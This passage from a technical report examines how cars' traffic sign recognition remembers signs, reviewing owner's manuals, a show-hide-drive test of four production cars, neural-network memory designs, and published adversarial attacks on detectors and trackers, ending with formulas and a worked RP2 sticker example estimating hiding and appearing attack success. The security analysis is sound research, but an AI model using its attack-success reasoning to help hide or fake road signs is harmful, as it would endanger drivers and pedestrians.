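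Owner's manuals give the rules for the second record, though mostly without numbers. The most obvious rule is that the display changes when the car passes a sign with a different limit. Nissan describes the symbol in the 2025 Juke as the latest detected speed limit. An end-of-limit sign also changes the display. According to Volvo Cars' *Display mode for road sign information*, the V90 shows an end-of-limit symbol for 10 to 30 seconds, and the display then remains empty until the next speed sign.

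Replacement fails when the camera misses the sign that should have ended the limit. Volvo Cars' *Road sign information* for the EX30 warns owners about "lingering signs", symbols that stay on after the car has missed the end of a restriction. The other rules exist largely to handle such cases.

Turning is the most common of these. Mazda ends the display when the car's sensors detect a change in direction. In Toyota's *Road Sign Assist (RSA)*, the display ends when the system determines that the car is on a different road, for example after a left or right turn. In Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System*, the symbol may change or disappear when the driver turns at an intersection with the turn signal on, so a driver who forgets to signal may still see the old limit. According to Kia's *Operation*, a page on the company's speed limit warning, the system can update the limit with no sign in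 view after a turn or U-turn, when the road type changes, or at the edge of a town.

Many cars also let a limit expire. Volvo is unusual in giving times: in the V90, the symbol goes out about five minutes after the car passes the sign, or about three minutes if the car has map data but no mapped limit for that stretch of road. Five minutes is 4 km at 30 mph and about 9 km at 110 km/h. Toyota uses a distance without a new sign, Honda uses "a predetermined time and distance", and an older edition of Tesla's *Model 3 Owner's Manual* mentions only that "some time" may pass. In an older manual for the CX-5, Mazda ended the display a certain distance after the sign. The CX-30 page has no such distance, but the symbol goes out if the car exceeds the displayed limit by 30 km/h or more once a certain time has passed since the limit appeared, unless the navigation system has a limit for the road. Presumably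 Mazda takes such a speed as a sign that the limit is out of date, though a speeding driver would also lose the symbol.

A stored speed limit often remains after the driver switches the engine off, so it can last overnight while the car is parked. Kia's system restores the previous limit when the ignition comes back on. *Toyota Camry (XV70)*, a copy of that car's manual, describes the same behaviour.

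Under these rules, a car can display a limit for five minutes, or overnight, without storing the sign's position. That is longer than any tracker setting in the previous section would keep it. A test showing that a car remembers a limit for a long time is therefore weak evidence that it stored the sign's position.

### The show-hide-drive test

Wang, Xie and colleagues looked for location memory because attacks that had hidden signs from research detectors mostly failed on production cars. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, which they call C1 to C4. They had agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars, so they listed five models, including one they had not tested. C1 could read only STOP signs, C3 and C4 only speed-limit signs, and C2 both.

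With the car standing still, the researchers showed it a sign at the roadside ahead for 1 or 3 seconds. They then hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove the car past the place where the sign had been. They counted a STOP sign as remembered if the symbol disappeared after the car passed that place, and a speed limit as remembered if the symbol appeared there. They made three runs for each combination of car, sign, display time and waiting time, or 18 runs for each car and sign. The table combines the two display times, giving six runs for each waiting time.

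| Car | Sign | Remembered after 20 s | After 40 s | After 60 s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | STOP | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| C2 | STOP | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 18 of 18 |
| C2 | Speed limit | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 18 of 18 |
| C3 | Speed limit | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 18 of 18 |
| C4 | Speed limit | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 18 of 18 |

Three of the four cars remembered the sign every time, and the fourth never did. Those three needed at most one second of exposure to confirm a sign, and could need much less, since the researchers did not test shorter exposures.

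The overall figure of three cars in four combines different results for the two kinds of sign. All three cars tested on speed limit signs remembered them, but only one of the two cars tested on a STOP sign did. The evidence for location memory of STOP signs, which matter most to braking, therefore comes from a single car.

### What 18 runs can support

Three successes in three runs look conclusive but leave a lot open. A car that remembered signs only 37% of the time would still succeed three times in a row in about one series in twenty, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. Statisticians call 37% the one-sided 95% lower bound. For n successes in n runs, the bound is 0.05^(1/n):

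| Runs, all successful | Lower bound on the true rate | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | One car, sign, display time and waiting time |
| 6 | 61% | One car and sign after a 60-second wait |
| 9 | 72% | One car and sign with a 1-second display |
| 18 | 85% | One car and sign, all settings pooled |

The same arithmetic applies to failures. C1's 18 failures are compatible with a true rate of up to 15%.

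Pooling all 18 runs assumes that the rate is the same in every setting, which is false if memory fades. Successes after 20 seconds don't show what happens after 60. The bound for the 60-second wait is therefore 61%, unless there is an independent reason to think that waiting makes no difference.

The 18 runs can reasonably be pooled to estimate how reliably a car stores a sign that it sees for one to three seconds. Detection varies from run to run, since glare or an awkward viewing angle could keep the car from confirming the sign, but the waiting time has no effect on detection. A fixed timer would give the same result in every run. If C2 deleted signs after 50 seconds, it would have failed all its 60-second runs, so even one success would rule that timer out. The six longest runs are therefore plenty to exclude a fixed timer of less than a minute.

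Wang, Xie and colleagues concluded that the cars keep a sign "regardless of time", but their longest wait was 60 seconds, so their tests do not rule out a longer timer. Volvo's timer for a displayed limit runs for five minutes, and a pending sign could have a timer of that length too. The difference between a long timer and no timer is small for a car in a queue, but it could matter for a car that parks 30 m before a temporary sign and leaves after a road crew has removed the sign.

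The sample of cars is a bigger limitation than the number of runs. The researchers tested four cars that they could borrow or rent. Even if those cars had been drawn at random from all models, a result of three in four would be compatible with a true share as low as 25%. The researchers estimated that their setup represents at least 33.2% of the cars with traffic sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes every car sold by the five brands on the published list, one of which was a decoy they did not test. In their sales data, the four tested brands account for between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand was the decoy.

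### Time, distance or position

The car stood still throughout the wait, so two simpler kinds of memory would also have kept the sign for 60 seconds. One is a distance limit, which deletes a sign once the car has driven a set number of metres without seeing it. The other is an ordinary track that stops ageing while the car is stationary, which a designer might use so that the car does not forget signs in a traffic queue.

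The drive after the wait is stronger evidence against these explanations than the wait itself, because a frozen track starts ageing again once the car moves. If the track expires at the usual maximum age of about three seconds, a car travelling at 5 mph, the speed limit in the car park where the team worked, would cover about 6.7 m before then. The sign must be at least about 4 m ahead to be in the camera's view. A frozen track can therefore explain the results only if the sign was between about 4 and 7 m from the waiting car.

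A distance limit is harder to rule out this way. The gap between the car and the sign cannot have been much more than 50 m, roughly the range at which these cars detected signs, and any limit longer than the gap would have kept the sign in memory. But a distance limit alone does not explain why the display changed where the sign had been, because the system would also need something to trigger the change.

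A system could show a speed limit at the right place in normal driving without storing the sign's position. The sign leaves the camera's view about 4 m before the car reaches it, so the system could display the limit 4 m after losing sight of the sign. In the show-hide-drive test, the sign disappeared while the car was further back, so such a system would have shown the limit about 4 m after the car moved off, well before it reached the sign's position. Similarly, a system could clear a STOP sign whenever the car has stopped and driven on. In the test, that system would have removed the symbol as the car set off.

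The change at the sign's position is therefore the best evidence that C2, C3 and C4 stored a position, better than the 60 seconds. Its strength depends on how closely the change matched that position, but Wang, Xie and colleagues give only a yes or no for each run. A yes could mean that the display changed within half a metre of the position or several metres beyond it. If the sign also stood at the same distance from the car in every run, a rule based on a fixed distance could have produced the match by coincidence. That seems unlikely for three cars of different makes, but moving the sign between runs would have tested this.

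A stationary car cannot use its own movement to estimate distance, so the results also suggest that the three cars relied on the sign's apparent size, its position relative to the road surface, or another sensor such as radar.

The test may therefore have produced a false negative. A car that can estimate a sign's distance only while moving would have had no position to store in this test and would have relied on an ordinary track. C1 could be such a car, and might remember STOP signs well on the road. It could equally have a display timer like Mazda's, or time-limited tracking with no location memory. Since the shortest wait was 20 seconds, the test also cannot distinguish a two-second memory from a 15-second one, a difference that matters at a stop line.

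### A test that separates the explanations

A better test varies time, distance and position independently. Three kinds of run are enough to tell the main candidates apart, as long as each exceeds the limit it is meant to reveal. In all three, the tester shows the sign to the car from about 30 m, hides it, carries out the manoeuvre and then drives past the spot.

| Manoeuvre while the sign is hidden | Timer | Timer that pauses at standstill | Distance limit | Stored position |
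|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still for 10 minutes | Forgets | Remembers | Remembers | Remembers |
| Creep 20 m towards the sign at 1 mph (45 seconds) | Forgets | Forgets | Remembers | Remembers |
| Reverse 20 m and return, five times (200 m) | Forgets | Forgets | Forgets | Remembers |

In the first run, the drive to the sign has to be short, or even a timer that pauses will run out before the car gets there. Driving 30 m at 5 mph takes 13 seconds, too long for a three-second track, so the tester should add a few runs with the sign only 5 or 6 m ahead. If a car passes those runs but fails the longer ones, its timer pauses.

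Reversing can give misleading results, because some cars delete signs when they change direction. This can be checked for by reversing once, for 5 m. If the car deletes the sign after that, it has a rule based on direction, and the 200 m run is not evidence about distance.

The tester should also hide the sign at several distances, say 15, 25 and 35 m, and record how far the car travels before the display changes. That distance will rise by 10 m at each step if the car stores the sign's position, and stay the same if the car keeps the sign for a fixed distance. These runs take little effort, and they close the main gap in the published test. One video that shows both the dashboard and a mark on the ground is enough to measure the result. At 5 mph and 30 frames a second, the car moves about 7 cm between frames, so most of the uncertainty will come from the delay in the display, which at 0.2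 seconds amounts to 45 cm.

A tester can use a smaller sign to find out how the car estimates distance. A sign at 80% of the standard size, 25 m away, looks as large as a full-size sign at 31 m. If the car relies on apparent size, it will change the display about 6 m late. If it uses radar or its own movement, it will change the display in the right place. The tester should run the test with the car stationary when it sees the sign and again with the car moving, because a moving car has more information. The moving version also resolves the doubt about C1. If a car forgets signs it saw while stationary but remembers those it saw while moving, it has location memory and needs movement to use it.

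The tester can also vary the route by turning off before the sign, with the turn signal on in half of the runs, and rejoining the road beyond it. If the limit appears anyway, the car has not linked the sign to its road. Driving past the spot in the opposite direction, or along a parallel lane 15 m away, tests whether the system uses the sideways coordinate. After a normal pass, the tester can reverse past the spot to see what the car does with a used record. If the STOP symbol returns when the car drives forward again, with the sign still hidden, the software had only switched the record off rather than deleting it.

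How the sign disappears also matters. If a helper carries it away, the camera has a clear view of the place where it stood, and a careful system might infer that the sign is gone. If a van parks in front of it, the system has no such evidence. A car that deletes the stored sign in the first case but keeps it in the second is using a more sophisticated rule than any of those above, and a tester who used only one method would misjudge it.

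The dashboard shows a STOP symbol as soon as the car detects the sign. If the symbol stays on for as long as the car remembers the sign, a tester can hide the sign and film the dashboard to see when the symbol goes out. One ten-minute run then replaces a series of runs with different waits. A pending speed limit doesn't appear until the car passes the sign, so testing it requires separate runs. A sensible series of waits is 2, 5, 15 and 60 seconds, then 4, 6 and 10 minutes, which starts within the range of ordinary trackers and extends beyond Volvo's two timers.

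Three runs of each kind are enough to identify a fixed rule, but measuring reliability takes many more. If the car never fails, a tester needs 29 runs to show with 95% confidence that it remembers at least 90% of the time, and 59 runs to show that it remembers at least 95% of the time. With one failure, the 90% test takes 46 runs instead of 29. If a run with a one-minute wait takes three minutes, 59 runs take about three hours, so it makes sense to identify the rule first and then measure reliability in one setting that matches the intended use.

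### Clearing memory between runs

Repeated runs are only worth counting if each starts with an empty memory. Suppose a car shows a 25 mph limit at the end of one run and keeps it for five minutes. If the car reaches the sign's position in the next run within that time, the display already reads 25, and the tester cannot tell a remembered sign from one left over from the previous run.

Some older cars have a reset command. In the Opel Insignia, the driver can clear the "traffic sign memory" from a menu, and a chime confirms it. In the Corsa, according to a manual hosted by ManualsLib, the driver holds a button on the turn signal lever for three seconds, and a "Default Sign" then stays on the display until the car detects another sign. That symbol is useful because it proves the displayed memory is empty.

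In other cars, the tester has to clear the stored sign using the deletion rules in the manual. Restarting the car doesn't work in the Kia and Camry systems, because the old limit comes back. Turning at a junction works in several makes, though in a Honda the turn signal must be on. Waiting works in a Volvo without map data, but it takes five minutes per run.

The most practical method is to drive past a second sign with a different limit, such as 35 mph, before each run. The display then starts from a known value, and a remembered sign shows up as a change from 35 to 25. This method also works if the car ignores a new sign with the same limit as the old one.

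None of these methods necessarily clears a pending sign, because it is stored in a separate record. After a run in which the car turned off early, the 25 mph sign may still be stored at its old position and may appear the next time the car drives past. Some systems might also keep a sign's position from one drive to the next, as a private map. Testing at a site that no commercial map covers, as Wang, Xie and colleagues did, does not prevent this, because the car could have learned the position from the tester's earlier runs.

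Blank runs detect both problems. The tester resets the car, displays no sign, and drives past the spot. If the 25 mph limit appears, the reset has failed or the car has learned the site, and the earlier successes are suspect. One blank run in every five or so, at random points in the series, would catch a fault early. The tester should also mix the order of waiting times and distances. If all the one-minute waits came last, a car that had gradually learned the site would seem to remember the sign for longer than it does.

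## Memory inside neural networks

A tracker and a location memory both keep a list of signs. Learned memory instead carries forward features, which are the arrays of numbers that a network computes from an image before identifying what the image contains.

Tesla moved to learned memory after trying a hand-written program. In *Tesla AI Day 2021* (2021), Andrej Karpathy, who led the company's vision team, described how the program joined detections of kerbs across cameras and over time. Its settings were extremely hard to tune, so the team trained the network to do the job. The hit count H and reserved age R are settings of that kind. In a learned memory, the equivalents of these settings come from training and are not listed in a configuration file.

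### Queues, grids and queries

The simplest learned memory is a queue. The network saves the features of each frame and drops the oldest set when the queue is full, as in *MemFusionMap* (2024). The driving model in *MindVLA-U1* (2026) saves only a compressed summary of each frame, which limits the computation needed.

Old features describe the road from the car's earlier position. Many networks therefore convert camera features into a bird's-eye view, a grid in which each cell describes one patch of ground. Before using an old grid, the network shifts and rotates it to match the car's current position and heading. Location memory makes the same correction to the coordinates of a single sign.

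*MapTracker* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a map-building network with a grid of 50 by 100 cells that reaches 15 m to each side and 30 m ahead and behind. Each cell is 0.6 m square and holds 256 numbers. At 30 mph and 20 frames a second, the car moves 1.1 cells per frame, so the network has to interpolate between cells, which spreads each cell's contents slightly into its neighbours. The network maps only crossings, lane dividers and road boundaries. If it handled signs, a STOP sign would enter the grid when it was 30 m ahead, 4 m before the example car had to start braking to stop comfortably.

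A grid can also be a running memory, which the network updates in every frame instead of saving separate copies. In a simplified form,

new memory = a × old memory + (1 − a) × new features.

If a network keeps a fraction a = 0.9 of its memory at each new frame, one bad frame makes up 10% of the memory when it arrives and 1% after 22 more frames, and its share never reaches zero. In Tesla's version, a "spatial recurrent neural network", the update depends on the scene. While a passing car hides a patch of road, the network can leave the features for that patch unchanged, which is equivalent to setting a to 1, and update them again once the view is clear.

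The third form is the object query, a set of numbers that represents one object. In each frame, the network combines the query with the new image's features, outputs a position and class, and passes an updated query to the next frame. The query carries the object's identity, so the software does not have to match boxes. Fresh queries detect new objects. Chen and colleagues combine queries with their grid. After the first frame, an existing road element stays if it scores above 0.5, while a new one has to score above 0.6. These thresholds serve roughly the same purpose as R and H, but the score depends on everything stored in the query and the grid.

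In normal use, learned memory mostly stops objects from flickering. *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025) compares versions of one map-building network, StreamMapNet, with and without memory. Memory raised average precision from 51.7 to 63.4 and the score for how consistently road elements stay present from 87.0 to 96.6. The score for steady position barely changed (97.8 and 97.7), and the score for steady shape fell from 95.1 to 92.3.

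How long a network can usefully remember also depends on its training. Chen and colleagues trained theirs on clips of five frames, the current one and four drawn from the previous ten. At two frames a second, a common rate for this kind of data, those ten frames cover five seconds. This training does not reward the network for keeping a feature through a one-minute wait. The network might still keep it, but only a test would show whether it does.

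### Saving features by time or by distance

Karpathy explained Tesla's choice using the example of a car waiting at a red light. The network has to predict that the car is in a turning lane and that the next lane goes straight on. The markings and signs that show this may be well behind the car. Tesla's time-based queue saved features about every 27 milliseconds, or roughly once per camera frame. During the wait, it would fill with features from nearly identical views of the junction and lose those of the signs. Tesla therefore added a space-based queue, which saves features each time the car has travelled a fixed distance. *Tesla AI Day* (kimbochen, 2021), a set of notes on the talk, gives 1 m as an example.

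Tesla did not give the length of either queue. If each held 100 entries, they would cover the following:

| Situation | Saved every 27 ms | Saved every 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| Driving at 30 mph | Last 2.7 s (36 m) | Last 100 m (7.5 s) |
| Driving at 60 mph | Last 2.7 s (72 m) | Last 100 m (3.7 s) |
| After 60 s at a red light | Last 2.7 s, all at the line | The 100 m before the line |

If the car passed a lane sign 40 m before the line, the time-based queue would need more than 2,200 entries to keep that sign through the minute's wait. The distance-based queue would need about 40, however long the light stays red.

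The distance-based queue, by contrast, saves nothing while the car stands still. If a lorry ahead moves and uncovers a sign for only two seconds, the time-based queue alone records the sign, and that queue drops it within a few seconds. Tesla used both queues, but even together they would not keep that sign for a minute.

Chen and colleagues' network keeps a buffer of grids from the last 20 frames. For each frame, it picks the four old grids saved closest to 1, 5, 10 and 15 m from the car's current position. Because the buffer is limited by number of frames rather than distance, a ten-second stop at two frames a second fills it with grids from one spot. Anything older survives only as a trace inside those grids.

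Distance travelled also overstates how much new road a car has covered when the car retraces its path. A car that reverses 20 m and returns five times, as in the last test of the previous section, would add 200 entries to a queue with 1 m spacing and push out the sign. *SceneBound* (2026), which concerns 3D reconstruction from video rather than driving, would avoid this because it saves a frame only if the camera is at least a set distance from every stored position. Another solution is to keep a single grid for the whole scene, as in *Occupancy Learning with Spatiotemporal Memory* (2025). For 20 seconds of driving at two frames a second, a queue would store 40 grids. The scene grid takes the space of about four of these on average and 18 at most, and it does not grow while the car waits.

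### What production cars use

The Tesla talk dates from August 2021 and does not show what the company's cars run now. It also gives signs a limited role as clues to the layout of lanes, which differs from storing a STOP sign until the car has obeyed it. However, the network's output included the positions of traffic signs, so the software that received this output could have kept its own list of them.

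A Tesla patent from the same period, *Vision-based machine learning model for autonomous driving with adjustable virtual camera*, gives more detail about memory by time. For vehicles and pedestrians, the network combines 12 to 16 frames spread over the previous three to nine seconds, so it can follow an object that is briefly out of sight. A separate bird's-eye-view network handles static things such as lane markings and crossings. However, a patent describes designs a company wants to protect, which may differ from what it sells.

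The show-hide-drive test by Wang, Xie and colleagues offers indirect evidence. The cars stood still while the sign was visible, so a distance-based queue would have saved nothing, and a time-based queue of a few seconds would have dropped the sign before the shortest wait, 20 seconds, was over. Car C1, which always forgot the sign, could therefore have had either kind of queue or both. The three cars that remembered the sign after 60 seconds must have had another form of memory. An explicit record is the simplest explanation, though a scene grid like Tesla's would also fit.

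### How much a corrupted history matters

The closest published test to one on traffic signs used a traffic cone, which also stands still. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) digitally inserted a cone into recorded scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset and ran BEVFormer, a camera-based detector with a bird's-eye-view memory, on those scenes. With full access to the detector, they adjusted the cone's colours to hide it. They then kept the current image and its adversarial cone fixed, and changed only the earlier frames.

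| Cone in earlier frames | Cone in current frame | Average detection score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 0.24 | 71% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 0.10 | 86% |

Success means that a cone the detector would normally find scored below 0.3. The current image was the same in both rows, so the difference must come from memory. But an ordinary cone scored 0.79, so the current image caused about four-fifths of the total drop, even with a clean history.

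The range was also short. A version of the cone trained for several viewing angles scored 0.07 at 6.5 m but 0.60 at 10 m. The example car must start braking hard 15 m from a STOP sign, so a hiding attack with that range would take effect too late to prevent the braking.

In Cui and colleagues' test, the adversarial cone was always in the current image, so the test cannot show how long the effect of a corrupted history lasts once the current image is clean. Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ATLAS* for vehicles detected by LiDAR. They simulated a roadside device that deletes a vehicle's LiDAR points in bursts of 32 frames (3.2 seconds). With a detector that combines four frames, the attack hid the vehicle in about 47% of cases when only the current frame was corrupted, and in about 90% when all four were. Once the current frame was clean again, the attack's success rate fell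 to about 15%, although the other three frames were still corrupted. With a detector that has 32 frames of history, the rate fell from about 85% to 10% at the same point.

These detectors give the newest frame more weight than the memory of earlier ones. Bad earlier frames therefore do little harm once the view is clear, but clean ones are only weak protection against a corrupted new frame. When three clean frames were followed by a corrupted fourth, the detectors still missed the vehicle in nearly half of the cases.

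Zhang and colleagues also tested single-frame and four-frame versions of one detector, CenterPoint. The extra frames cut the attacker's success rate from 77% to 59% in the widest removal attack. However, they raised the success rate from 32% to 45% when the attacker used the largest number of false points to create a phantom vehicle at a fixed place. Explicit memory involves the same trade-off between hiding and appearing attacks.

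Memory may not be the only cause. Developers often train LiDAR detectors by pasting extra objects into scenes, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this teaches the detectors to accept phantoms. When the researchers added a memory to another single-frame detector, removal attacks became less successful at all six widths, by at most five percentage points. Phantom attacks became more successful in five of six settings.

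### Attacks on trackers that use queries

The damage can last longer in trackers that pass queries from frame to frame. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked five such trackers on MOT17 and MOT20, two sets of pedestrian videos with about 21 and 150 people per frame, respectively. They used the trackers' internal states to calculate small changes to the image, each lasting one frame and altering each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels.

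The first attack, memory corruption, makes each person's query differ sharply from its previous state, so the tracker fails to link the two. The second, flooding, creates false tracks that use up the limited number of queries. The table gives association accuracy, a score out of 100 for how well the tracker keeps each identity attached to the right person.

| Tracker | MOT17: clean | Corruption | Flooding | MOT20: clean | Corruption | Flooding |
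|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOTR | 70.4 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 75.9 | 42.2 | 47.7 |
| MOTRv2 | 74.7 | 59.4 | 50.0 | 80.7 | 70.7 | 36.6 |
| MeMOTR | 79.6 | 49.2 | 50.0 | 83.2 | 44.2 | 70.9 |
| Samba | 79.4 | 51.9 | 64.4 | 83.3 | 79.8 | 66.3 |
| CO-MOT | 74.9 | 55.9 | 51.9 | 80.4 | 67.0 | 44.6 |

The drops range from 4 to 44 points, but not all of them require an attack on memory. Daedalus, an older attack that floods a detector with false boxes, reduced MOTRv2's score on MOT20 to 36.8 and CO-MOT's to 43.6, about as far as the new flooding attack did. The evidence for a weakness in memory itself comes mainly from MeMOTR, which has a long-term memory. On MOT20, Daedalus reduced its score only to 74.7, while memory corruption reduced it to 44.2. The gap is similar for Samba on MOT17. When Bouzidi and colleagues removed the part of the attack that breaks the link between successive states, Samba's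 overall tracking score on that dataset rose from 48.0 to 61.6, close to the 62.9 it scored without any attack.

In one MOT17 sequence, a single attacked frame made MeMOTR drop every track, and MeMOTR did not begin to form new ones until 15 frames later. At 20 frames a second, that delay would last 0.75 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph would travel 10 m.

The team also simulated three-frame attacks on the camera itself, using either sound that shakes its stabilizer and blurs the picture or electromagnetic interference that adds coloured stripes. On MOT20, MOTR's association accuracy fell to 39.7 with blur and 51.7 with stripes, and the other four trackers lost 8 to 9 points.

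*SEE NO EVIL* (Bouzidi, Liu and Al Faruque, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, examined how many frames an attacker has to corrupt. It tested attacks on two referring trackers, which follow only the objects that match a written description. TempRMOT keeps eight frames of history for each object, while TransRMOT uses only the previous frame. On the Refer-KITTI driving videos, a digital attack on five frames reduced TempRMOT's association accuracy from 67.7 to 46.6.

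They varied the number of attacked frames on one video, with the description "persons wearing pants". The scores below combine detection and association.

| Attacked frames | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempRMOT (8 frames of history) | 89.3 | 59.6 | 45.5 | 39.9 | 37.6 | 35.3 |
| TransRMOT (previous frame only) | 73.1 | 50.6 | 44.7 | 34.5 | 33.6 | 36.7 |

Bouzidi and colleagues concluded that memory protects against one or two bad frames but not more. Their identity switch counts support this, since the switch rate immediately after one attacked frame was 7.9% for TempRMOT, which has the longer memory, and 47.2% for TransRMOT, which doesn't. Their combined score does not support it, because after one bad frame it fell by 30 points for TempRMOT and 22 for TransRMOT.

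They also found that a longer history helped. With two attacked frames, the score rose from 43.1 with two frames of history to 58.0 with eight. But in the first experiment, the eight-frame setting scored only 45.5 on the same video with the same number of attacked frames. Two runs with the same stated settings therefore differed by nearly as much as the claimed benefit, so this result is weak evidence that a longer history helps.

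### From pedestrians and cones to signs

None of these four studies tested traffic signs or a complete car. They altered recorded data or simulated interference with a sensor, and the three camera studies assumed full access to the network. An attacker with a printed pattern can't change every pixel of a single chosen frame. Flooding also seems less of a threat to sign tracking. A road scene contains far fewer signs than a MOT20 frame contains people, so false tracks would have to fill many more free queries.

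A pattern on a sign is there from the moment the sign comes into range, so the memory never receives a clean view of that sign. The closest match is the cone test with an adversarial history, in which memory helped the attacker. If the pattern loses its effect as the car approaches, the LiDAR results suggest that the first clean views will quickly outweigh the bad ones, whereas the tracker results suggest a delay of up to about a second. Either way, the car would have enough time to brake for a STOP sign that becomes clear at 40 m.

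An attack is more worrying if a lorry hides the sign just after the attack has worked, because the network then gets no new view of the sign to correct its memory. A network that doesn't update hidden patches of its grid would keep the error for as long as the lorry blocks the view, whether the error is a false STOP sign or a missing real one. None of the four studies tested this, but a tester could do so by combining an adversarial sign with the show-hide-drive procedure.

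### Why a bad feature is hard to find and remove

A stored sign consists of a class, a position and perhaps a few counters, whereas one MapTracker grid holds 1.28 million numbers and the buffer of 20 grids holds 25.6 million. Training can spread the evidence for a sign over many numbers, which also help represent the kerb and the lane beside it, so no particular number stands for "STOP".

Engineers can still find out whether memory caused an error. They can replay the recorded drive with the same current image and a blank or clean history, much as Cui and colleagues did with the cone. If a false STOP sign disappears, the history was responsible. This test works in a laboratory after the event, but it does not identify which numbers to change.

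Removing the error is harder. The safest method is to clear the whole memory, as the planner in *MomADv2* (2026) does when a new scene begins, the previous frame is missing or the interval between frames is wrong. But this would also erase the record of the cyclist behind the van. An engineer could instead erase only the grid cells around the sign, but interpolation and later processing may have spread its features further. Deleting the sign's query is not enough either, because a new query can detect the sign again from the grid.

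Waiting for an error to expire works only in some designs. If each entry in an eight-frame queue comes from a single frame, a bad frame is gone after eight more frames. In MapTracker, each entry also contains information from earlier entries, so dropping the oldest entry may not remove its errors.

Bouzidi and colleagues argued in 2025 that learned memory lacks a reliable way to detect its own corrupted states, whereas a Kalman filter at least keeps an estimate of its uncertainty. Some newer designs partly address this problem. The scene grid in *Occupancy Learning with Spatiotemporal Memory* stores 101 numbers per cell, including 18 object-class scores and one measure of uncertainty. *PredMapNet* (2026) keeps a separate map for each road element and lets old evidence fade. *MomADv2* compares remembered driving plans with new ones and gives less weight to those that disagree. Engineers can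 get more information from these memories, but a pattern that produces the same confident error in every frame would pass a check for uncertainty or disagreement.

A car can also combine both kinds of memory, with a network that uses past features to detect signs and ordinary software that keeps a list of confirmed signs. The list shows which signs the car is acting on, and entries can be deleted. But if a deleted false sign is still in the network's features, the network may detect it again in the next few frames and put it back on the list.

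## Calculating how memory changes attack success

When a car has location memory, an attack's success depends on whether the car ever stores the sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues used this to derive two formulas, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks, that estimate system-level success from frame-level rates. Researchers can measure frame-level rates without a production car.

### Counting the chances to store a sign

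Let d be the distance over which the detector can find an untampered sign, v the car's speed, and t the shortest time for which the sign must be detectable before the car stores it. The car covers v × t metres in that time, so the approach contains

m = d / (v × t)

stretches of that length, and each is one chance to store the sign. The show-hide-drive test put t at no more than about one second for the three cars that remembered signs.

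A hiding attack has to succeed at every chance, because the car keeps a stored sign until it has passed it. If the attack succeeds at chance number j with probability fⱼ, and the chances are independent, then

SysHA = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ.

An appearing attack needs to succeed only once. It fails only if it fails at every chance, so

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ).

If an attack succeeds half the time at each of five chances, it succeeds in 0.5⁵ = 3.1% of approaches as a hiding attack, which must work every time, and in 1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9% as an appearing attack, which must work at least once. The table gives the same calculation for other values of m, and the success rate an attacker would need at each chance to succeed overall half the time.

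| Chances (m) | Hiding success at a 50% rate | Appearing success at a 50% rate | Rate needed for even odds, hiding | Rate needed for even odds, appearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% | 71% | 29% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% | 87% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 93% | 7% |

The example car from the start of the report can detect its STOP sign from 50 m down to 4 m, so d is 46 m. At 30 mph, the car has 3.4 chances if t is one second, and a hiding attack needs a rate of 82% to have a 50% chance of succeeding. If t is only 0.2 seconds (four frames), the car has 17 chances and the attack needs a rate of 96%. Doubling the speed to 60 mph halves the number of chances, which makes hiding attacks easier and appearing attacks harder.

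Wang, Xie and colleagues considered two to five chances realistic, since a sign is usually visible for at least two to five seconds. At m = 5, the gap between the two kinds of attack is at most 93.8 percentage points, though they describe this figure as the minimum. The gap is that large only when the success rate per chance is 50%. At 90% it is 41 points (59% against almost 100%), and at 98% it is 10 points.

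In practice, researchers measure an attack's success in distance bands, often 5 m long, which rarely match the stretches of length v × t. The formulas therefore divide d into n equal bands and use each band's average frame-level rate for all the chances inside it. Each band contains m/n chances, so with f₁ to fₙ now standing for the rates in the bands,

SysHA = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(m/n)

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)]^(m/n).

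SysHA is the geometric mean of the band rates, raised to the power m. A single low value sharply lowers a geometric mean, so SysHA depends on how an attack's successes are spread over the approach. Suppose a car has two chances to detect a sign, one in each half of the approach, and an attack's frame-level success rate averages 50%. If the rate is 50% in both halves, a hiding attack succeeds 25% of the time and an appearing attack 75%. If the rate is 0% in one half and 100% in the other, a hiding attack never succeeds and an appearing attack always does.

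### A worked example: the RP2 attack

RP2 is a sticker attack that Eykholt and colleagues published in 2018. Wang, Xie and colleagues reproduced and printed it, then measured outdoors how often it hid a STOP sign from YOLO v2, the detector it was designed for. Its success rate averaged 56.8% over 30 m, which looks moderately effective.

For a car at 25 mph (11.2 m/s) that needs one second to store a sign, m = 30 / 11.2 = 2.68, so each 5 m band contains 0.447 chances. If the car needs half a second, each band contains 0.895. In the table, each band's rate is raised to the power of 0.447 or 0.895 accordingly.

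| Distance to sign | Frames in which the sign was hidden | Factor for t = 1 s | Factor for t = 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 0.827 | 0.684 |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 0.526 | 0.277 |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 0.357 | 0.127 |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 0.677 | 0.458 |
| Whole approach | average 56.8% | product 10.5% | product 1.1% |

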